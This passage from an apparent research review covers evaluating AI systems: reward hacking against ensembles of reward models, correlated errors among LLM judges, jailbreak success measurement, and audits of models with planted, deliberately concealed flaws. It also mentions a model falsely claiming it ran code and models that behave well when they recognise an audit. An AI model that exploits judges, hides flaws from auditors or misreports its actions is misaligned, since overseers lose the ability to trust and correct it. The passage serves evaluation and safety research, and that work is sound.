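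Merging did not end reward hacking either. Fu and Xue used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as their gold standard, and the merged model's policy still peaked and then declined on its score, though it ended well above the single model's policy. Lowering the permanent expert's weight from 75% to 10% brought back the familiar pattern of a rising reward and a falling gold score. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models under test, so it may have missed some hacking, as the T5 evaluator did. The eight experts also start as identical copies and learn from the same data, so they could easily share errors.

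### What still stands from the 2023 studies

The two 2023 studies used reward models that are tiny by current standards, so their exact percentages are unlikely to carry over. Their common finding, that several reward models are better than one when their errors differ, has held up, and a theorem now supports it. The stronger claim that cautious aggregation eliminates overoptimization should be limited to the synthetic setting in which it was found.

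The case for cautious rules in particular has weakened. In Fu and Xue's comparisons, the policy trained on the mean did better against the merged model than those trained on the minimum or with a variance penalty. Together with the results on human preferences, this suggests using the mean by default unless there is reason to think the reward models are very noisy.

Varying the pretraining still looks worthwhile, but repeating the T5 experiment with a current frontier model would mean pretraining it five times. To avoid that expense, a developer is more likely to combine existing models from different companies. These models can still share a weakness that the policy can exploit, as Rentschler and Roberts's four judges did.

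Developers can also compare the policy's responses with the preference data, which was the simplest part of Eisenstein and colleagues' work. Counting lists reveals a jump in their share from 8% to 50%, even if every reward model gives them high scores. This check requires no further reward models, but someone has to think of the feature first.

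## How much independent information do several judges give?

In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, a policy learned to fool four judges at once, each from a different developer. AI judges also make the same mistakes as each other on ordinary test questions, when no policy is training against them. These shared errors limit how much an evaluator gains by adding judges. Researchers can measure them wherever they have correct answers.

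### The effective number

The usual argument for a panel of judges is Condorcet's jury theorem, which also came up in the debate about climate models. It implies that if the judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

Correlated errors weaken this argument. Suppose each of k judges makes an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of r. The average of the k errors then has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, while the average of n independent errors has a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

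n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number of judges is k if the correlation r is 0, and 1 if r is 1. For r between 0 and 1, it stays below 1/r however many judges the evaluator adds. If r is 0.4, for example, the limit is 2.5, and nine judges already give 2.14.

### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges was 2.18.

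Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns as the real judges at three levels of difficulty but voted independently. The next table compares the accuracy of the real panel, the simulated panel and the best single judge on this task (MNLI) and three others.

| Task | Effective number | Real panel | Best single judge | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
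| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's tiny lead on MNLI is within the noise, and it lost to its best member on the other three tasks.

More sophisticated aggregation hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one on any task. Weights based on correlated errors, like those in the section on aggregation rules, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

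Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they would be from independent judges. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label for 319 pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. That is about one error in 11, compared with about one in 5,000 for independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented.

Some of the apparent shared error comes from the human labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI pairs, but for 22 of these, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the "correct" label. Unreliable labels make independent judges look correlated, just as noisy observations do with climate models. But they don't explain most of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

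Choosing judges from different developers did not remove the correlation either. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for groups of seven. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them slightly less independent, with an effective number of 1.94.

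### When a panel beats its best member

An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), found that panels work well. It tested a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, on grading answers to factual questions. It measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of questions, the panel's kappa was 0.763, its members' ranged from 0.726 to 0.749, and GPT-4's was 0.627. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

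Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues reported results for each panel member. Their panel beat its best member on two of the three single-step question sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and scored slightly below Haiku on the third. The panel's large lead over GPT-4 is less impressive because telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

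Two differences may explain why this panel did better than Kohli's. Its judges saw a correct reference answer for each question, so their shared gaps in knowledge mattered less. They were also about equally good, whereas on Kohli's SNLI task one judge was much better than the panel as a whole, and equal votes let weaker judges outvote it.

Experiments in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) support the point that combining models works better when they are of similar quality. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member of the group. But when the models had roughly equal accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

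A panel can also be useful when it is less accurate than its best member, because identifying that member requires labelled answers. On MNLI, Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel reached 72.0%, so an evaluator who picked a judge at random would, on average, have done worse than one who used the panel.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

Language models in general often make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

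Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answers, but accuracy had a larger effect. On the first leaderboard, agreement between two models' wrong answers was 2.2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the accuracy effect, since accurate models that give the true answer would then be counted as making the same mistake. Another pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. In a panel of judges, such a pair would count as two developers, but the second model would add almost no information to the first.

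Shared errors also bias judges' scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A wrong answer then counts as correct if the judge made the same mistake, and a right answer counts as wrong if the judge was mistaken. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

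Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with judges that graded free-text answers. They first measured how similar two models are beyond what their accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them if their answers were independent. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

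Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. More similar models also tend to be more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

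So an evaluator can't avoid this bias just by ensuring that no judge grades itself. If versions A and B of a system come from different base models, a judge that shares more of B's blind spots could make B look safer. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that newer judges won't automatically fix the problem.

### Thirty-two judges

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended Kohli's test to 32 judges. The effective number, calculated from right and wrong answers as before, was between 1.97 and 2.23 on the three language tasks. It was 1.68 when a different panel of 32 judges classified 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, which is the closest of the four tasks to a safety evaluation.

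But the effective number depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. People disagree on many of these items, and an evaluator may want to know what share would choose each label. Li and colleagues compared the 32 judges' votes with the labels of 100 people and found that the judges estimated these shares about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. For toxicity, the panel did about as well as one and a half people. A third measure, which reflects how many different ways the judges err, gave an effective number of 4.2 to 6.5 on the language tasks. It is higher because judges can err in varied ways while their average stays far from the human labels.

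Choosing judges well helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five and of seven judges on all four tasks. In each case, some panels were more accurate and had more varied errors than the panel of the individually most accurate judges. Swapping at most two members of that panel was enough to raise the third measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked among the top six, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. Li and colleagues selected and scored these panels on the same items, so some of the accuracy gain may be luck.

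### What disagreement can detect

When people have labelled a sample of responses, an evaluator can calculate the effective number. Without such labels, it is tempting to use the judges' disagreement instead. Afrin and Shihab show what this misses. As in the discussion of the convergence theorem, averaging J judges shrinks the error u that is specific to each judge, but not the error c that they all share. If all these errors are independent, the mean score's error has a variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while

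expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The shared error doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement, because adding the same number to every score leaves their spread unchanged.

Suppose four judges each have an error variance of 1. The correlation between two judges' errors is then the part of that variance they share.

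| Correlation | Variance of the mean score's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

Among panels of equally accurate judges, the one with the most disagreement has the most reliable average. Judges that rarely disagree may all be very accurate, or they may be mediocre and make the same mistakes.

No other calculation from the scores can reveal a shared error either (see the section on aggregation rules), so the evaluator needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the judges err.

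### How much a search can exploit

Best-of-n makes shared errors more harmful because it tends to select responses that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on the average overrating when a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score.

Let z₁ to z_K be the errors in the K mean scores, and let v be their variance. The main assumption is that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, in the sense that the average of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. Write E for the average over repeated draws. For any positive λ,

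exp(λ · E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max z)] ≤ K · exp(λ²v/2)

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality: the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The right-hand step holds because the exponential of the largest error is one of K positive terms, so it can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which leaves

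E[max z] ≤ √(2v log K)

The selected response is one of the K candidates, so on average the judges overrate it by no more than this. The proof doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent of one another.

With four judges, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625. For K = 32, log K is about 3.47, so the bound is √(2 × 0.625 × 3.47), or about 2.08. With infinitely many judges, v falls only to 0.5 and the bound falls to 1.86. A single judge has a bound of 2.63, so adding three judges gives most of the possible reduction.

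Drawing more candidates quickly cancels the remaining benefit of adding judges. If the developer replaces the four judges with infinitely many but draws 76 candidates instead of 32, the bound returns to 2.08. However, the bound grows slowly at large K. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises the bound for four judges by about 41%, to 2.94.

The judges may also overrate one response and underrate a better one, in which case the selected response may be worse than the best candidate, by up to twice the bound on average. In practice the losses should be smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed errors. The average overrating of the selected response never exceeded 56% of its bound.

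Reinforcement learning can break the assumption behind the bound by moving the policy towards responses where the judges' errors are much larger, such as the double-length summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but the extension holds only if the errors stay equally well controlled at every step.

### Tests with real judges

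Afrin and Shihab also tested all 31 possible panels drawn from five judges, using school maths problems from GSM8K. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Afrin and Shihab compared six aggregation rules on 120 held-out problems and reported this comparison for the full panel of five.

At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 problems. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 12 of these problems. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and weights based on correlated errors each did so for 13, a method that models the judges' shared errors for 11, and the best single judge for 9. None of these differences from the mean is statistically reliable. With so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest advantage for one of the rules, but even the best rules selected a wrong answer for 31 of the 44 problems that had a correct one.

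Panels of five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, averaged over all the panels of each size (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). They also overrated the selected answers less.

To guarantee anything about a real panel, the evaluator has to estimate v, which requires some measure of true quality. Noisy human labels and stronger judges both distort the estimate when used as this reference, because their errors look like errors that all the judges share. In one simulation where v was 0.625, a reference with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Comparing the judges with two references with independent errors removes the distortion, and brought the estimate back to 0.62.

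Finding two such references is hard. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models tended to rank responses to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders, so they can't both be good measures of quality there.

On GSM8K, where one reference was a check against the correct answer, they tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the overrating. The measured variance was typically about 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. As a result, in all 855 cases they examined, the guaranteed limit was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale permits. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

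### Disagreement as a guide to labelling

Because outside evidence is expensive to collect, developers want to collect it for the responses where the ensemble is most likely to be wrong. They could ask people about the cases on which the members disagree most. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this with reward models for text summaries. The members started from the same pretrained model and differed in their final layer and training examples. Choosing 4,096 comparisons by the members' disagreement gave no better accuracy than choosing them at random.

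Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on the full data, so they knew the exact probability of each label. They then checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed more on cases where its predictions were further off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

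They suspect that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that different pretraining makes reward models more diverse, which fits this explanation. Earlier work on simulated robots and video games had found that choosing comparisons by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Choosing them this way might therefore work better for language models if the members were more varied.

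A recent small test by Afrin and Shihab didn't settle whether prompts that judges disagree on make better training data than random prompts. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs from the prompts where the judges disagreed most, and another on pairs from random prompts. The judges supplied the preference labels. On a separate reward model's scale, the model trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 higher, with a 95% interval of −0.023 to 0.069 over three training runs.

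### When every model is wrong

An evaluator also can't tell from the effective number how often the whole panel will fail at once, which is what matters if one missed case could be serious. If all the members are wrong on a fraction β of the questions, any rule that picks one of their answers, including a majority vote, can be right on at most a fraction 1 − β.

Chen proves that with three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine β. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of the questions. If instead four patterns are equally likely (only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three), all three are wrong on 25%. If the number of wrong models is always zero or two, again with four equally likely patterns, all three are never wrong together. Every pair of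 models has a correlation of zero in all three cases, so the effective number is always 3.

Chen then measured β for 67 models on 330 competition maths questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, and a few faulty answer keys would change the estimate noticeably. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed on the same five.

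At least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Chen then removed the answer options and had five AI judges grade the free-text answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete grades. When dozens of models choose among a few options, one will often be right by luck, so a multiple-choice test can fail to reveal questions that none can actually answer.

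## Does a result hold when the attacker or the hidden flaw changes?

One successful attack is enough to show that a system can fail, so evaluators can combine attacks more easily than judges' scores. Researchers first combined attacks systematically to test image classifiers, and later did the same with language models. They have also built suites of models with planted flaws to test whether auditors can detect the flaws.

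### Worst-case accuracy

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The threat model limits the change, for example to at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels for any pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. With several attacks, an image counts as safe only if every attack fails:

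worst-case accuracy = average over images of [ min over attacks of s(image, attack) ]

where s is 1 if the classifier is still right and 0 if it is wrong. Here is an invented example with five images.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
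| 5 | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the lowest accuracy under a single attack, which is 60% here. How far it falls below that depends on how much the sets of images misclassified under each attack overlap. If A and B had both fooled the classifier on images 1 and 2, and C only on image 2, worst-case accuracy would also have been 60%.

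Taking the minimum is easier to justify here than for reward models, because a reward model can underrate a good response. A successful attack produces an image within the allowed limits that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone can check it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better one might have worked. So on a given set of images, the measured accuracy is at or above the true robust accuracy, and adding an attack either brings it closer or leaves it unchanged.

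### AutoAttack

By 2020, many published defences had turned out to be much weaker than their developers had reported. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed badly tuned attacks and a lack of variety among them. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and reports the worst case. Three use the classifier's gradients, which show how its output would change with each pixel. The fourth searches at random and needs only the output scores.

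The random search is useful because a classifier can resist gradient-based attacks without being robust. If a developer multiplies all its scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same, but the gradients can round to zero. The standard attack of the time then has no gradient to follow and fails, so the classifier looks robust.

Croce and Hein tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, where theirs was 0.03 percentage points higher. Among the 49 classifiers that didn't rely on randomness, accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 and more than 30 points below it for eight. One classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 64% had 0% in their test.

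Another classifier shows how misleading a single attack can be. It was right on 79.3% of unaltered images, and its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. One of the four attacks never succeeded, so accuracy under it stayed at 79.3%. Accuracy fell to 40.0%, 32.3% and 20.4% under the other three, and to 18.5% under all four together.

Most of the benefit of combining the four attacks came from not having to know in advance which one would work. For 46 of the classifiers, the combination never lowered accuracy by more than about 2.2 points beyond the strongest single attack. But the strongest attack varied between classifiers, and three of the four did very badly on at least one, leaving accuracy 59 to 89 points higher than the best attack did.

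### Attacks that the developer did not expect

The four attacks in AutoAttack search in different ways, but they all work within the same limit on how far an image may change. Real attackers need not respect that limit. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore built ImageNet-UA, a test with six attacks that developers are not supposed to use in training. They include warping the image, adding artificial fog or snow, and altering its compressed form. For each attack, the score is

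UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

A score of 100 on an attack means the model does as well as models trained specifically to resist that attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks.

The most popular defence at the time was to train on images altered by an attack that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. When Kang and colleagues raised that amount from 4 to 16, the score against this familiar attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score against the six unfamiliar ones fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing only the familiar attack would have made the stronger training look better. Training against a different standard attack gave an mUAR of up to 50.7. Training against both at once took twice as much computation and raised this only to 50.9.

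Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, went further, with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They compared 16 defended classifiers using a competitiveness ratio:

CR = 100 × (the model's accuracy under an attack) / (the accuracy of a reference model trained on that attack)

They report both the average and the lowest ratio over the 180 attacks. If a model gets 40% under one attack where the reference gets 80%, and 5% under another where the reference gets 50%, its ratios are 50% and 10%, so its average is 30% and its lowest is 10%.

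Among the 16 classifiers, the highest average score was 67.76 and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Every classifier did worse than random guessing against at least one attack. The three with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and were the least accurate on unaltered images. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, mainly because of one attack that warps the image.

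These worst-case scores show that none of the defences is broadly robust, but they are a poor basis for choosing one. The top two scores, 3.30 and 3.04, each depend on one attack out of 180. The average distinguishes more finely between defences, but its weights should ideally reflect how likely and how damaging each attack is. The risk models in the next section are attempts to estimate both.

### Families of attacks on language models

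A jailbreak is a way to get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. The industry consortium MLCommons tested 39 models with and without jailbreaks, and all of them did worse under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings. In its white paper, MLCommons calls this difference the resilience gap and requires the same evaluators for both measurements, so that a change of evaluator can't produce a gap.

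Most jailbreaks have settings that an attacker can vary, and papers often report only the most successful configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two families of jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests, using nine configurations of the first family and 36 of the second. The last column of the table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one configuration succeeded. For the first family, this percentage is based on three of the nine configurations.

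| Target model and attack family | Average configuration | Best configuration | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first family | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, first family | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, second family | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, second family | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second family | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best configuration's success rate overstates how well the attack typically works, by a factor of five for the second family on Mistral-7B. It also understates how many requests an attacker could get through by trying several configurations, by 18 to 33 points. The configurations succeed on different requests, so combining them helps much more than it did with AutoAttack, where combining attacks added at most about two points to the best one.

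Some of this gain probably comes from repetition, though. In the second family, each configuration was tried once per request, so the attacker gets 36 attempts per request in the last column but only one in the column before it. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so trying the best configuration 36 times might also succeed on more requests than trying it once. A fairer comparison would use the same number of attempts in both columns.

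The judge is a bigger problem, because deciding whether a response is harmful usually takes another model, which can be wrong, whereas anyone can check that a classifier has mislabelled an image. The judge's false alarms add up as the number of attempts grows. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then 36 attempts per request would make a safe model appear to fail on about 30% of requests. So adding attacks to a test of a language model doesn't always make the estimate more accurate.

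*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) shows how much jailbreak success rates depend on the attack and the judge. It tests seven small open models against five families of attack, including direct requests. Over all seven models, success rates ranged from 7.7% for direct requests to 62.3% for the most effective family. Llama-3-8B had the lowest average success rate over the five families, 17.2%, but the family that worked best against it succeeded 64% of the time. Gemma2-9B had a higher average, 26.0%, but a lower maximum, 56%. With 50 requests per family, the two maximums differ by only four requests, so the results don't clearly show which model is safer in the worst case.

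Those figures count partly harmful responses as successes. Counting only fully harmful ones lowers the overall success rate from 29.1% to 2.6%. The scoring rule can also change how the models rank. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of the seven models (0.4%) when only fully harmful responses counted, and the highest (40.8%) when a set of fixed rules replaced the judge. Varying the attacks while keeping one judge would not have revealed this.

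These are small models, and frontier developers have put much more work into their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Like worst-case accuracy, these estimates depend on the best attack anyone tried, so a cheaper one may exist. But they distinguish between models that would all count as breakable to an attacker with an unlimited budget.

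### Searching for planted flaws

In the tests described so far, the evaluator knows which failure to look for. In an alignment audit, the auditor has to discover whether a model has an unwanted tendency and what it is. Testing auditors on naturally occurring flaws is hard because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, the right answer may be unknown. Researchers therefore train flaws into models on purpose and call the results "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

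In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different flaws among them. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another criticises AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each flaw in two ways, training the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models admitted to the flaw when asked, so they added one of two kinds of concealment training. The weaker kind used only examples of answers that don't reveal the flaw. The stronger kind also used confessions as examples of what not to say. With 14 flaws, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training, this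 makes 56 models, 14 for each combination of methods.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the flaw, and another model checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the flaw in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied openings, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format. Without the helper, the same technique was no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent never used the technique in two thirds of the runs. So a ranking of tools also depends on the agent that uses them, and a stronger agent might need less help.

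### Ranking tools on one kind of flawed model

The 58.0% is an average over four very different classes of models. On models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the best tool reached 86.6%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. With the stronger concealment training, it reached 82.6%. The classes are equally large, so these figures imply an average of about 31% on the two classes trained on conversations. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat.

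The tool would therefore have appeared to more than double an auditor's success rate if the benchmark had contained only the easiest class, and to be hardly worth using if it had contained only the hardest. The tool may do well on the easiest class because continuing a text resembles the way those models learned their flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 models with the weaker concealment training, which could have made the tools work better on such models. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the best tool also worked on document-trained models with the stronger training.

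Tools that inspect a model's internal activations showed a similar pattern. Five such tools averaged 46.9% success on the easiest class, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat, but they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat on models with the stronger concealment training. One reason is that a noisy tool can distract the agent from questions that would have worked.

The difference between classes affects what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw and that an audit never flags a sound model. If the audit detects 86.6% of flaws, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 1.5%. If it detects 22%, roughly the average over all the tools on the hardest class, the probability falls only to about 8%. An auditor who doesn't know which class a new model resembles should therefore put the probability above the 1.5% implied by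 the headline result, towards 8%. A clean result would be even weaker evidence if the model recognised the audit and behaved well throughout it.

A tool with a lower average success rate can still be useful if it finds different flaws. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a collection of automatically generated test conversations with the model, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. But it found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with ordinary chat. It found a flaw involving animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Separate audits with and without the test conversations would probably find more flaws than either alone.

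However, they would also produce more wrong guesses. Every model in the suite has a planted flaw, and one correct guess out of ten counts as a success, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. Researchers could measure this by adding unaltered models to the suite.

### How the planting affects detection

Sheshadri and colleagues did not make the behaviour equally strong in every class, and a flaw that shows up more often may be easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that, with few exceptions, the models showed a given habit about equally often.

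How easily a tool could detect the habit still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the habit, the detection tool or the underlying model. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, compared with 16.3% in models that had learned the habit by imitating a flawed model's responses.

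It also did badly, at 10.8%, when Szablewski and colleagues put the habit into the original training data instead of adding it afterwards. This method is arguably the most realistic of the seven, because a natural flaw would probably also come from the original training data. The low score suggests that suites like AuditBench, which add the flaw to a finished model, may overstate how well some tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models.

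Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so adding random seeds to a benchmark can't replace structural variation. But Szablewski and colleagues tested the shuffling on only one of the three habits, which was hard to detect with their tools anyway.

But more realistic models aren't always harder to audit. Planting a flaw can damage a model in other ways, and *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured this damage in two published suites. In one suite, the quality of the models' ordinary chat had fallen to about 86% of the original on a normalised scale. The paper also re-examined 19 models from the lottery study with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its habit (rank correlation 0.76). This kind of damage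 can therefore make a good tool look bad, even though artificially planted flaws can also flatter a weak one. It is hard to know which effect is larger for a particular tool without testing it on several kinds of model.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

AuditBench's main results all come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, although Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. All 56 models learned their flaws through the same kind of narrow additional training. Comparing the four classes therefore can't test the assumptions they share. The obvious remedy is to try the tools on flaws that nobody planted.

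Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a different kind of audit. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. They measure

recovered share = (behaviour score after training a fraction p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them)

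and compare the result with other models, or with other behaviours in the same model.

The method told the flawed model from the sound one in five pairs that Kane and colleagues had trained themselves, where ten prompting attacks had failed. It also distinguished seven of AuditBench's Qwen versions from the original Qwen model, even though the training examples were related to each planted flaw but didn't match it exactly. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven because their flaws showed clearly, so the method might do worse on the rest.

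They then tried two flaws that nobody had planted: Gemma 3 27B's tendency to produce distressed-sounding responses in long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it has run code when it can't. For the Qwen flaw, training 5% of the parameters recovered 64% of the full effect. It recovered nothing for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large-scale search had not found in Qwen.

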